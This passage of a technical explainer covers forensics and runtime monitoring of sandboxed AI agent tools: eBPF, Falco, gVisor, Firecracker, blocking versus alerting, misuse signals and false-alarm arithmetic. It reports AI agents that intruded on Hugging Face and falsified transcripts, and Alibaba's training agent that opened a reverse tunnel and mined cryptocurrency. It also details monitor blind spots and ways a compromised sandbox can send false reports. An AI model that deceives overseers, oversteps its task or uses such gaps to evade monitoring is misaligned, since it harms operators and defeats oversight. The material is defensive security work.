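Investigators had to work out what thousands of commands did and which secrets they had exposed. For this, Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models through their makers' online services. The services blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

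The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. The attackers' data and the credentials in it stayed on the company's own systems.

The agents had compressed and scrambled much of what they sent, and a first automatic search of the captured traffic found only about a quarter of the secrets that investigators found once they had worked out how to decode it. A company that replaced only the credentials from the first search could have left most of the stolen ones working.

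Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model that they can run themselves before an incident. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives similar advice and suggests testing any commercial model on real malicious material in advance. A test with harmless sample logs could easily miss the problem. A small company may not have the hardware for a large model, but it can find out beforehand which outside service or specialist would accept malicious material.

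The model that analyses the logs is exposed to prompt injection through file names or commands that the attackers wrote. It should therefore run without internet access or permission to change anything.

Investigators also need records, and Hugging Face was partly lucky to have them. It reconstructed much of the intrusion from the agents' own logs, which it retrieved from an outside sandbox that the agents had used as a base. It compared those logs with its own, a worthwhile precaution because some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their transcripts. Hugging Face also used its own records to settle questions that the agents' logs could not. The internal database's log showed no changes from the compromised nodes, and the network records showed no sign that the data had been copied in bulk.

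## Where a monitor can see a tool's processes

Hugging Face's July alert came partly from tools that watch programs as they run. In an ordinary container, such a tool gets its best information from the host's kernel, which handles every system call. gVisor and Firecracker handle most system calls outside the host's kernel, so a monitor on the host gets much less information about what the script is doing.

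A simple monitor could read the list of running processes once a second, but it would usually miss a program that runs for only 10 ms. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) warns that hostile scripts can finish before a periodic check notices them. Many monitors therefore have the kernel report each event as it happens.

### How eBPF reports an event

On Linux, monitors often watch a tool's processes with eBPF, a feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. An eBPF program attaches to a hook, which is a point in the kernel's code such as the end of the system call that starts a program. Whenever a process causes the kernel to reach that point, the eBPF program runs and can read the details of the event.

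A mistake in kernel code can crash the whole machine, so the kernel checks each eBPF program before loading it. According to Cui and colleagues, the checker rejects a program unless it can establish that the program will end, use only valid memory and call the kernel's functions correctly. Loading an eBPF program also requires special privileges, which an untrusted tool shouldn't have.

An eBPF program can keep data between events, such as a list of the processes that belong to the chart tool. It passes its records to an ordinary program through a ring buffer, a block of shared memory that it reuses from the beginning when it reaches the end. The kernel doesn't wait for the ordinary program to read the records, which keeps the slowdown small, but the monitor loses events if that program falls too far behind.

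These checks keep a faulty monitor from harming the kernel, but they don't protect the monitor if the kernel is compromised. Cui and colleagues assume the kernel is sound. In an ordinary container, a flaw like Copy Fail could give hostile code control of the monitor as well as the host, which is one more reason to send records to another machine immediately.

### From a new process to a Falco alert

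Falco is an open-source monitor that compares events with a list of rules. It collects the events with eBPF, or with a kernel module on kernels too old for its eBPF program. Falco's *Default Rules* include one for somebody opening a shell in a container. Its condition begins:

```
spawned_process and container and shell_procs
  and proc.tty != 0 and container_entrypoint
```

The first line matches when a program on a list of known shells starts inside a container. On the second line, `proc.tty != 0` means that the shell has a terminal attached, so a person is probably typing. The last term requires the shell to be the way into the container, which excludes shells started by a program already running there. The rest of the condition lets the operator list exceptions.

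Suppose an engineer uses the Kubernetes command `kubectl exec` to open a shell in the chart tool's container:

1. The container software creates a process in the container and asks the kernel to run the shell in it.
2. The kernel loads the shell. As the system call ends, the kernel reaches Falco's hook and runs the eBPF program there.
3. The eBPF program copies details such as the shell's path and arguments into the ring buffer.
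4. Falco, an ordinary program on the host, reads the record and adds what it knows about the parent process and the container.
5. Falco finds that the event matches the rule and issues an alert with the user, the command and the parent process.

Engineers often open shells for good reasons, so Falco gives this alert a low priority and suggests using it mainly as context when other rules fire in the same container. The rule would not catch a hostile chart script that starts a shell, because Python would be the parent and there would normally be no terminal. The operator can write a version without the two terms on the second line and limit it to the chart tool's image. That version should cause few false alarms, since the chart tool never needs a shell.

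Falco's default settings leave other gaps because they load only the rules that the maintainers class as stable. The rule that detects a container contacting the cloud metadata address, as the agents did at Hugging Face, is in a less mature group that the operator has to install separately. The maintainers warn that this rule can be noisy and may need adjusting.

A monitor attached to one process can also miss that process's children. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) raises this problem in describing an eBPF monitor for testing attacks on agents. Docker containers are harder still to track because Docker's background service starts them, so their processes are not descendants of the agent that requested them. The paper's monitor handles both problems by following every new child process and all Docker-related commands.

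Falco watches the whole machine, which avoids that problem, but it can still drop events. According to its notes for version 0.44.0, Falco then fills the gaps in its records by looking up the processes still running. This lookup can't recover a process that has already ended.

### Asking the Sentry

When a script inside gVisor starts a shell, the Sentry creates the new process, so Falco's hook on the host doesn't fire. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* explains how the Sentry can report such events to a separate program outside the sandbox. It can report every system call, as well as other events such as the start of a container.

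The operator chooses which events to send. For the chart tool, a short list could cover program starts, file openings and connections:

```json
{
  "trace_session": {
    "name": "Default",
    "sinks": [
      { "name": "remote",
        "config": { "endpoint": "/run/monitor/chart.sock" } }
    ],
    "points": [
      { "name": "syscall/execve/enter",
        "context_fields": ["container_id", "process_name"] },
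      { "name": "syscall/openat/enter",
        "context_fields": ["container_id", "process_name"] },
      { "name": "syscall/connect/enter",
        "context_fields": ["container_id", "process_name"] }
    ]
  }
}
```

The monitor listens on the `endpoint`, a socket on the host. In an example from a May 2024 version of the project's documentation, gVisor runs a container that only prints a word every five seconds. The monitor receives events showing, in order, that process 1, `bash`, is copying itself, that the copy is process 110, and that process 110 is starting `/bin/sleep` with the argument 5. This is as much detail as Falco gets from the kernel in an ordinary container.

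If the operator supplies the list when the sandbox starts, the monitor gets these events from the beginning. The operator can also connect the monitor later, but it will miss any earlier events. By default, the sandbox won't start if it can't reach the monitor. The `ignore_setup_error` setting removes this safeguard, so an operator should leave it off for untrusted code.

If the monitor stops responding, the Sentry can either drop an event or keep trying to send it, which may slow the tool down a lot. The Sentry counts the events it drops, so the operator can tell when the record is incomplete. The monitor can raise an alert, but it can't use this connection to refuse a system call, because it sends nothing back after the initial handshake.

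The stream is also only as reliable as the Sentry. Under gVisor's guidance, developers should assume that an attacker may have taken over the Sentry and check everything it sends, including the size of each field. Each sandbox has its own connection, so a compromised sandbox can't corrupt another's records. An attacker who controls the Sentry could still send a false account of what the tool did. The host's own measurements of processor time and network traffic are a useful check on that account.

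Falco once supported this stream, but no longer does. InfoQ (2022) reported that engineers from Google and the security company Sysdig had connected gVisor and Falco. Falco deprecated the connection in version 0.43.0, saying that few people seemed to use it and that gVisor didn't supply everything Falco needed for all its event types. Falco (2026) removed it in version 0.44.0, on May 26.

An operator who relied on the connection will notice, because Falco refuses to start if it finds the old settings. But someone who installs Falco today and then moves the chart tool to gVisor may get no warning. Falco will keep running but report nothing from inside the sandbox, just as it would if the tool were behaving well. The operator can write a receiver for gVisor's event stream, using the Go and C++ examples from gVisor's developers, or use a commercial monitor that accepts the stream, such as Upwind's.

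### Watching a Firecracker microVM from outside

Firecracker hides even more from the host. The guest's own kernel starts processes and opens files, and it has no built-in way to report them to the host. The host can measure the processor time that the Firecracker process uses, how much data it reads from and writes to the disk images, and any traffic through a network card or vsock. If the chart script reads a file it shouldn't, the host sees at most a request for numbered disk blocks, or nothing if the guest already has the file in memory.

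These measurements would still reveal a chart job that runs for a minute or returns 40 MB, but not one that tries to open a network connection. A microVM without a network card can't make the connection, so the attempt fails inside the guest and the host has no record of it. The spreadsheet is safe, but the operator loses a good warning that the script is hostile.

The operator can get this information by running a monitor inside the guest and sending its records to the host over vsock. The monitor uses some of the guest's memory and adds a little to the startup time, which may matter for a microVM with 256 MB that runs for two seconds. Code that takes control of the guest, for instance through Copy Fail, can stop the monitor from sending records or make it send false ones.

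Records that the monitor sent before the takeover are safe on the host. The operator can also have the monitor send a short message every few hundred milliseconds. If the messages stop while the microVM is still using the processor, something is wrong, though the cause may be a bug. A careful attacker could keep the messages going, so their arrival doesn't prove that all is well.

A monitor on the host can also watch the Firecracker process itself. Firecracker normally makes very few kinds of system call and does not need to start a shell. If it starts one, the guest has probably escaped. The same is true of the Sentry in gVisor.

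The table below shows what an operator could learn about the chart tool in each setting.

| Event | Ordinary container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script starts a shell | The host's kernel reports the program and its arguments | The Sentry reports the same, if the operator has turned this on | Only a monitor inside the guest can report it |
| The script opens another file | The host's kernel reports the file's name | The Sentry reports the name | The host sees disk reads at most |
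| The script tries to connect to a website | The host's kernel reports the address | The Sentry reports the address | Without a network card, only a monitor inside the guest can report it |
| The job runs for a minute | The host can measure each process | The host can measure the whole sandbox | The host can measure the whole microVM |
| What an attacker must control to falsify reports of processes and files | The host's kernel | The Sentry | The guest's kernel, or the monitor in the guest |

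Stronger isolation can make the host's records more reliable. An attacker who takes over the host's kernel from an ordinary container can falsify everything the host records from then on. If the tool runs in a Firecracker guest instead, an attacker who takes over the guest can falsify its reports, but the host's figures remain correct unless the attacker also escapes to the host.

### Connecting actions to instructions

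Even a complete list of system calls doesn't show why a program made them. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) points out that a kernel monitor records `connect()` and `write()` but not "send email", and has no access to the user's original request. For example, the malicious version of postmark-mcp connected to Postmark's servers just as the legitimate version did, so a kernel monitor would probably have found nothing unusual. The paper recommends kernel monitoring as a backstop for systems that interpret the meaning of an action.

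*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to connect the two kinds of information. It attaches eBPF programs to the functions that encrypt and decrypt an agent's messages, to read what the agent and the language model send each other. Other eBPF programs record when the agent or its descendant processes start programs, open files or make connections.

AgentSight links an action to a model's reply if the process that performed the action descends from the agent, if the action follows the reply within 100 to 500 ms, or if both contain the same file name, web address or command. It then uses a second language model to assess whether the actions in the combined record fit the agent's task.

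Zheng and colleagues timed three jobs with the coding agent Claude Code, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time the agent took to study a code repository, 4.9% to writing code and 0.4% to compiling the repository, for an average of 2.9%. An agent's running time varies with the model's replies, so three runs are too few to measure such small differences precisely, but they suggest that AgentSight adds little to the running time.

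The team also describes three test cases:

- **A prompt injection:** An agent had to build a C program. The project's instructions led it to a web page with a hidden command to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack with high confidence.
- **A loop:** A research agent kept calling a search tool with the wrong inputs and repeating the same mistake. The second model correctly identified the cause.
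- **A team of agents:** Six coding agents worked on one project. The record showed that some were waiting for others and for locked files.

These cases show that the method can work, but they include only one attack and no count of false alarms. The second model is itself exposed to prompt injection. AgentSight also copies everything an agent sends to its model, which can include customers' data and passwords, so the operator has to protect these records.

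AgentSight is best suited to an agent that runs on the same machine as its tools. For the hosted chart tool, the model's reply may arrive at a web server while the script runs in a sandbox on another machine. To match the reply to the script, the operator would have to give each job a number and include it in both machines' records. If the script runs in gVisor or Firecracker, AgentSight's probes on the host have the same blind spots as Falco's.

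*Agent-Warden*, from September 2026, marks every file that the agent's processes write, and then marks any process that reads one of those files. It can therefore connect a script that saves a file to an unrelated program that opens it half a minute later. A monitor that follows only parent and child processes would miss that connection. Marking files this way could help an operator trace what happens to a chart after it leaves an ordinary container, since trusted programs outside may act on a malicious file.

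In the test by Cui and colleagues, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and a separate program later read it. Agent-Warden rebuilt the whole chain in all 120 runs, on two types of processor. It added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time of a test that repeatedly started programs and used files. But the researchers designed the chain themselves. Agent-Warden also doesn't yet follow data through network connections, shared memory or io_uring. It can lose its marks when the machine runs short of memory, and always loses them when the machine restarts.

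### Alerting afterwards or blocking beforehand

Falco reports a system call after the kernel has carried it out. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) gives this as the reason Falco's rules can only raise alerts. An alert is often enough for harm that builds up slowly, such as a runaway script using too much processor time, but it is much less useful if a script has just sent a spreadsheet to a stranger.

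Tetragon is another open-source monitor based on eBPF. It filters events inside the kernel and passes on only those the operator wants, which saves time when a program reads or writes a lot. Tetragon's *Enforcement* describes two ways it can also act on an event inside the kernel. It can make the kernel skip a system call and return an error to the program, or it can kill the process.

Killing a process doesn't always stop the action that triggered the kill. If Tetragon kills a script for writing to a file, the data may still reach the file. When the action must not finish, the documentation recommends returning an error as well as killing the process. This takes little extra work. In the sensitive-file example in Tetragon's *Policy Enforcement*, the blocking version differs from the observing one only by a section that kills the program and returns an error.

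*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* reports a similar result for Falco. Falco's rules could block an action when the same test was attached to a hook that the kernel reaches before it acts.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed measurements of how much this slows programs down. The system, which shares some developers with AgentSight, lets an agent or operator write rules such as "don't save changes until the tests have passed". It can block an action, kill the process afterwards or just notify the agent. With 32 rules loaded and none of them matching, opening a file took 6.9 microseconds instead of 0.6, and starting a program took 315 instead of 248. Replaying an agent's recorded actions took 1.9% longer. Compiling the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer, and up to 8.4% longer with more rules.

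If the chart script opens an assumed 1,000 files, mostly Python libraries, ActPlane would add about 6 ms, or 0.3% of the script's 2-second run time. For a coding agent that opens 2 million files, it would add about 13 seconds. This overhead is rarely a good reason to go without a monitor, though a service that does large builds should measure it.

The table compares four systems that respond at different points. KAIROS, described below, holds actions while it waits for a decision. The figures come from different tests and machines, so they show only the rough scale.

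| System | Response | Delay | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBPF-PATROL | Blocks a system call | 23 microseconds on average to decide | Under 2.5% |
| ActPlane | Blocks, kills or notifies | Median of 176 microseconds to observe a forbidden program start | 1.9% to 8.4% |
| KAIROS | Holds an action | Until the monitor, a model or a person decides | About 1.9 ms per file operation and 1.2 ms per network request |
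| AgentSight | Alerts | Up to 500 ms to match events, plus the second model's analysis | 0.4% to 4.9% |

*eBPF-PATROL* (2025), a paper on a monitor for containers and virtual machines, also reports that 99% of decisions took no more than 41 microseconds. But in ActPlane's tests a small write took about 0.8 microseconds, so a script could make more than 100 of them in 100 microseconds. Killing a process very quickly can still be too late to protect the data, a problem that blocking the call before it runs avoids.

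The main drawback of blocking is that a mistaken rule breaks a legitimate job, while a mistaken alert only wastes somebody's time. ActPlane's developers tested it on 190 recorded tasks, using rules written by a language model. It caught 77% of the 114 tasks that broke a rule, but also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 that followed the rules, in 17 cases because the rule was too broad. A careful operator would run new rules in alert-only mode on real jobs and start blocking once the false alarms stop. The chart tool does so little in normal use that this shouldn't take long.

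An operator can also block an agent's tool calls before they reach the operating system. Grasso's *Introducing Prempti* describes an experimental tool that applies Falco's rules this way and can allow a call, deny it or ask the user. It needs no special privileges, and it gives the agent an explanation when it denies a call. But if an agent writes a program and runs it, Prempti sees the command that starts the program but not what the program does. In ActPlane's tests, three systems that work at the tool-call level caught only 34% to 40% of the violations, and almost none of those hidden inside another file.

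Some actions are hard to judge when they happen. For example, an agent setting up a code project may add a script that runs automatically whenever somebody saves a change. This is common and usually harmless, but an attacker could use the script to steal keys later. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that holds such an action instead of immediately allowing or refusing it. The agent continues with a private copy of the files, and the monitor applies or discards the change once a language model or a person has seen what happens next. The monitor can also hold requests to outside services, unless the agent needs the response to continue.

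On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, KAIROS reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, about as many as without protection. A stricter version that refused everything its policy didn't clearly allow was no safer, and the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. This is good evidence that, at least for general-purpose agents, blocking whatever looks uncertain can prevent a lot of harmless work while adding little safety.

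KAIROS runs outside a microVM, but it can observe more than a monitor outside Firecracker could. It uses a different VMM, Cloud Hypervisor, and a program on the host handles the agent's file requests, so the monitor gets the name of each file. This setup exposes some of the attack surface that Firecracker avoids by using a block device. The chart tool doesn't need this file monitoring because its only output is one image, which the program that collects it can hold until the checks are complete.

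## Signals that a tool is misbehaving

The chart tool normally runs one process for no more than 2 seconds, reading one spreadsheet and writing one small image without using the network. Anything outside that pattern is a signal, meaning evidence of misuse but not proof. Nearly every signal can also have an innocent cause, so the operator's first response should be one they won't regret if the job turns out to be harmless.

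| Signal | Likely misuse | Innocent cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unexpected child process, especially a shell, compiler or downloader | Running an attacker's commands or fetching a second program | A library runs a small helper program | Stop the job and keep the full command |
| Reads of credential files or environment variables | Stealing keys | A cloud storage library looks for keys as it starts | Replace any real key that the tool could have read |
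| A new network destination or an odd name lookup | Sending data out or fetching instructions | An update check, or a service that has changed its address | Block the connection and check what the tool read beforehand |
| Heavy disk reads or writes | Collecting files to steal, or encrypting them for ransom | A very large spreadsheet | Slow the job's disk access and compare the amount with the size of the input |
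| Sustained processor or memory use | Mining cryptocurrency | An endless loop or a large input | Throttle the job and let its time limit end it |
| A burst of new processes | Malware that copies itself or scans a network | Work that a program splits into parallel parts | Pause the sandbox |
| Denied system calls | Looking for a weak point in the sandbox | A library tries a newer call, then falls back to an older one | Record them, and investigate any that earlier runs never made |
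| Processes that outlive the job | Keeping access for later | A helper program has hung | Destroy the sandbox and find out what started them |

### Child processes and credentials

A rule against all child processes would soon block harmless code, such as a script that draws a chart. Matplotlib, a popular Python charting library, can start a small program that lists the machine's fonts, and Python's standard way of finding a shared library may run a compiler. The operator can allow those exact commands and treat any other child process as suspicious. This only works if the monitor records the whole command, because the name of a compiler, such as "gcc", doesn't show what the compiler was doing.

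Elastic's *GenAI Process Compiling or Generating Executables*, a detection rule for its monitoring software, covers AI tools that start a compiler. Elastic lists ordinary development work as a source of false alarms and suggests checking whether the new program is in a temporary folder, where attackers often prepare malware.

A tool reading a key is usually a worse sign than a tool starting a program. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) listed dataset jobs unexpectedly reading environment variables, cloud metadata and secret stores among the early signs to look for. Rapid7 sells security software, but the advice fits the published facts, since the agents got much of their access from credentials found in those places.

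Reads of environment variables are hard to monitor, though. The kernel places the variables in a process's memory when the process starts, so a script can read its own without making a system call. A monitor can record only indirect signs, such as the script starting a program that prints every variable. It is safer to keep real keys out of the sandbox and leave a fake one there that triggers an alert if it is used.

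### Network, disk and processor use

The chart tool has no network access, so even a failed connection attempt is worth an alert. A script can also send data out through DNS lookups by hiding it in the names it looks up. Very long names, or thousands of different names under one domain, are typical warning signs, although some large web services also generate long names for ordinary reasons.

Elastic's *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* is a rule that detects AI tools encoding data or splitting it into pieces shortly before opening a network connection. Many legitimate programs also encode files before uploading them, so the rule's guidance suggests checking whether the amount of encoded data is consistent with something such as a file of keys or a browser's stored data.

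An operator can judge disk use against the size of the input. If a 5 MB spreadsheet leads to 2 GB of reads, the script is probably reading something else. Processor use has no similar benchmark, but a miner usually takes as much processor time as it can get for as long as possible, whereas the chart tool uses the processor heavily for a second or two and stops. detection.fyi, a site that collects detection rules, lists one for processes that use a lot of processor time and have not appeared in the previous five days. According to its description, the rule may also flag legitimate software that nobody expected.

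CNCERT's *国家互联网应急中心预警*, a June 2026 warning from China's national internet emergency centre, describes Bonero-Miner, a "skill" (a package of instructions and code for an AI agent). It leads the agent to download a cryptocurrency mining program, which then keeps the processor busy for long periods. The skill's description openly mentions cryptocurrency, so checking skills before installing them, as CNCERT recommends, would catch this one more easily than monitoring.

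### A crash that exposed a theft

In March 2026, a burst of processes exposed a malicious release of litellm, a Python package that connects programs to language models from different companies. The release collected keys and passwords and sent them to an outside address, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). An MCP plugin in a code editor had installed it on a FutureSearch machine because another package depended on litellm.

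The malware had a bug that made each new Python process start another, and the machine crashed. An engineer investigating the crash found the malware. The theft itself involved several of the signals in the table, including reads of credential files, a connection to an unfamiliar domain and a program meant to keep running afterwards, but people noticed the flood of processes instead. Without the bug, the package could easily have gone unnoticed for longer.

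A process limit would have prevented the crash, but the malware might then have gone unnoticed unless somebody was recording which tools reached their limits. FutureSearch advised anyone who had installed the package to treat every credential on the machine as stolen. That is a lot of work, but it's hard to prove afterwards that the malware didn't send a particular file.

Denied system calls are usually a weaker signal. Harmless denials tend to be the same in every run, so a few new ones mean more than a large total. Leftover processes are easier to judge, because the chart tool's sandbox should be empty when the job ends. The operator deletes the sandbox anyway, so the main task is to record what was still running.

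### How Alibaba's staff traced mining to their own agent

In December 2025, a team affiliated with Alibaba described an incident during the training of ROME, a language model for agents. The team was using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward as the model attempts tasks. ROME practised by calling tools and running code in sandboxes on Alibaba Cloud.

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the team got its first sign of trouble from a firewall, not from training metrics. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

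The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured network rule or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The team then compared the firewall alert times with its system records and training logs. The strange traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs for those episodes recorded the agent starting the actions that caused the traffic.

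In the most striking case, the agent opened a tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. An outside computer can send commands back through such a tunnel, and rules that block incoming connections don't stop it because the connection starts from the inside. The agent also used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them.

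Processor use would have been a poor signal here because training keeps graphics processors busy all day, so mining could blend in. Mining traffic from a training server was plainly out of place. The firewall was also outside the sandbox. But its alerts identified only the servers responsible, so the team had to match the times against its own records to connect the traffic to an agent and its tool calls. An operator who wants to do the same needs accurate clocks on every machine and a job number in every record.

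Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes the incident more dramatically than the evidence supports. The paper reports that the behaviour went beyond the intended sandbox, but its account of the incident mentions no flaw in the sandbox software, so the agent may have used network access that somebody had left open. The account also omits the number of episodes and the amount of computing power used for mining.

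The team responded mainly by building training tasks that contained security traps, along with examples of an agent completing them safely. This may make such behaviour rarer, but an operator in the same position should also block the outbound route, because that works whatever the model has learned.

### Baselines for each tool

Suppose the same service has a build tool, which a coding agent calls to install packages and compile software. In a normal job, the tool starts shells, compilers and downloaders hundreds of times. It may also write several gigabytes and keep every processor core busy for ten minutes, so most of the table's signals would fire on every build.

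The usual solution is a baseline, a record of what a particular tool does when it works properly. For the chart tool, the operator could run it on a few hundred ordinary spreadsheets and note which programs start, which folders the script reads, which system calls the sandbox refuses and how long the slowest job takes. The build tool needs its own baseline, because a shared one would have to allow shells, and a chart script that opened a shell would then look normal.

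Each version of a tool should have its own baseline. When a new version arrives, the operator can repeat the test jobs and compare the results. If a minor update to a charting library contacts a new network destination, the operator should find out why before the update reaches customers. The comparison won't reveal code that waits for a certain date or customer, so monitoring has to continue afterwards.

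A simple baseline rule fires when something appears for the first time. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* fires when an AI tool on an Apple computer connects to a new network destination. Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* fires when a new program changes an AI tool's settings, and according to its guidance, any new but legitimate change will also trigger it. This is tolerable for the chart tool, which rarely does anything new, but a coding agent finds new packages and websites every day, so alerting on first appearances alone would produce many false alarms.

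### Process ancestry and outcomes

Process ancestry is the chain of programs that led to a process. The same program can be normal or alarming depending on what started it:

```
build tool -> make -> sh -> gcc
chart tool -> python3 -> sh -> curl
```

In the first line, a standard build program (`make`) uses a shell to run a compiler. In the second, a chart script uses a shell to run `curl`, which downloads files. `curl` would be normal under the build tool, so a rule that checks only the program's name would either raise false alarms on builds or miss downloads by chart scripts.

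Process names are weak evidence, because anyone can rename a program and a Python script can download a file without starting another program. For example, Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) fires when a process with a name such as `claude` or `cursor` accesses files that hold passwords or keys. If one of those tools starts a Python script that opens the file, the process name is `python3` and the rule doesn't match. The rule has a larger gap on Linux, where it currently covers creating such files but not reading them, so it gives very little protection against key theft on Linux servers.

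Another of the vendor's rules collects alerts from any process that descends from a known AI tool, however many programs are in between. In the February 2026 version (Elastic, 2026), almost any single alert was enough to trigger the rule. By November, Elastic (2026) required at least two different detections from the same tool's descendants and had more than doubled the list of detections the rule ignores. The guidance lists builds and package installations as causes of false alarms. The vendor doesn't explain the change, but a likely reason is that ordinary development work triggered too many alerts.

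Filtering alerts by process ancestry reduces noise, but it can also hide an attack if the operator trusts everything an approved tool starts. Elastic therefore recommends using ancestry to quiet alerts about repeated package installations while keeping alerts for credential theft and unusual destinations on, even for processes that an approved tool started. Running a compiler may or may not be a problem, but a build that reads the private key in somebody's home folder has already done something it shouldn't, whichever program it used.

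Research on network alerts supports this. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules caused significantly more work for security staff when they relied on indirect signs or didn't separate successful attacks from failed ones. Very general rules, which people often write to catch more attacks, also added to the workload. So a rule for the build tool should preferably name the files and destinations that matter, even though it will miss any that nobody thought of.

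### The false-alarm arithmetic

Suppose a service handles a million tool calls a day, and 10 of them are malicious. A detector flags 90% of the malicious calls, a figure known as its recall. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

That makes about 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than 1% are real. Because harmless calls outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one, even a tiny error rate produces far more false alerts than true ones.

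Axelsson's 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, makes this argument using a small office network with two intrusions a day. At the same false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson thought that with so few real alarms, nobody would care when one went off, and cited 1948 advice that burglars should tackle an alarm during working hours, when guards are used to false ones.

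In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre. Only 0.01% related to successful attacks, at least 27% were failed attacks, and about 49% were correct matches with a harmless explanation. The centre deliberately keeps parts of its network open to outside researchers, so alerts from a closed service should be more reliable.

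Reporting a detector's accuracy hides the problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, objects that accuracy counts ignoring harmless traffic as much as finding an attack. The detector above is right about 99.9% of calls, but one that never raised an alert would be right about 99.999%.

Now add a second signal, with 80% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Suppose that staff investigate only the calls that both signals flag. If the two are independent, the result is:

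- True alerts: 9 × 0.80 = 7.2
- False alerts: 1,000 × 0.005 = 5

About 7 of the 12 remaining alerts are real. If one analyst handles 12 alerts an hour, as Erbacher assumes, the daily work falls from 84 hours to about one. But nearly three of the 10 malicious calls now go unflagged, up from one. Investigating every call flagged by either signal would catch 9.8 of the 10 on average, but would produce about 6,000 false alerts.

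Independence is a strong assumption. If the first signal is a new child process and the second is a new network destination, installing a package normally triggers both. If half of the calls that falsely trigger the first signal also trigger the second, 500 false alerts remain instead of 5, and only 1.4% of alerts are real.

Dependence between the signals affects the true alerts much less than the false ones. One signal flags 9 of the 10 malicious calls and the other flags 8, so both flag either 7 or 8 of the same calls. The number of false alerts they share could be anywhere from zero to about 1,000. The main question when choosing a second signal is therefore whether the same harmless activity sets off both. For the build tool, credential reads and network destinations are a better pair than child processes and disk writes, which every installation involves. An operator can easily check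 the choice by running both signals on a week of ordinary jobs and counting how often they fire together.

Combining signals can work very well. Roelofs (2024) tested a method that combines weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. It found all 592 identified attacks with only 2 false positives. The test couldn't count attacks that nobody had identified, and the results may not carry over to other companies.

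A good baseline can have much the same effect with a single signal. If the operator has allowed for the font program and the few other known helpers, an unexpected child process might occur in only one harmless chart job in 100,000. With the same 10 malicious calls in a million and 90% recall, the operator would get 9 true alerts and about 10 false ones.

### Graded responses

Most alerts will still be wrong or uncertain, so an operator needs responses between doing nothing and shutting everything down. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes working out how long to wait before acting, because acting on every alert is expensive when so many are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. For tool code, the wait should depend on how quickly the suspected harm grows and whether anyone can undo it.

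Throttling means giving a job less processor time, disk access or network speed. It suits a harmless job that is using too many resources, because the job still finishes, but later. It does little against theft, since a private key is only a few kilobytes and can be sent quickly even on a slow connection.

Pausing is better when a person or a second program needs a minute to decide what to do. Linux can freeze every process in a control group, and Firecracker can pause a microVM. A paused job can't do more damage inside the sandbox, and it can usually continue if the alert was false. Network connections may time out during the pause, which matters for a job that builds software but not for one that draws a chart.

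The operator can then save a snapshot before ending the job. Killing a process erases its memory, which may include the only copy of a downloaded script. The snapshot also contains the customer's spreadsheet and any keys the tool held, so it needs strict access rules and a deletion date. Anyone who examines it should do so offline, because resuming the snapshot also resumes the hostile code.

If the chart tool's job is killed, the user can try again, so the operator can kill it automatically on a single strong signal, such as the tool starting a shell or attempting a connection. Killing a build that has run for an hour loses more work, so it makes sense to pause it first unless the tool has touched credentials.

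The operator has to revoke credentials separately, because a stolen key keeps working after the sandbox is gone. If a tool has read a real key without a good reason, the operator should replace the key before investigating why. Short-lived keys that serve one job are easy to replace. When 50 services share a key, the fear of breaking them can easily delay the decision.

The system should page someone immediately when an outcome looks serious or a problem may have spread beyond one sandbox. Examples include real credential theft, a shell started by Firecracker itself, or the same odd destination in several customers' jobs. At a million tool calls a day, the single detector above would page someone about every 86 seconds. Requiring the two independent signals together would reduce that to about once every two hours.

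Yang and colleagues describe an attack in November 2021 in which someone took over a server through a badly configured database and used it to scan other machines. The server made 1,069 login attempts over the web, each of which raised an alert. Analysts cut off the server's traffic, confirmed that it had downloaded a malicious file and suspended related servers. Six weeks later, they restored a saved image of the server to investigate it. Grouping the 1,069 alerts into one would have lost nothing and made other alerts easier to find.

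Attackers can also abuse automatic responses. If one suspicious chart job shut down the whole chart service, any customer could take it offline with a single spreadsheet. The response should therefore affect only that job, or that customer's jobs, until a person decides otherwise.

### What monitoring misses

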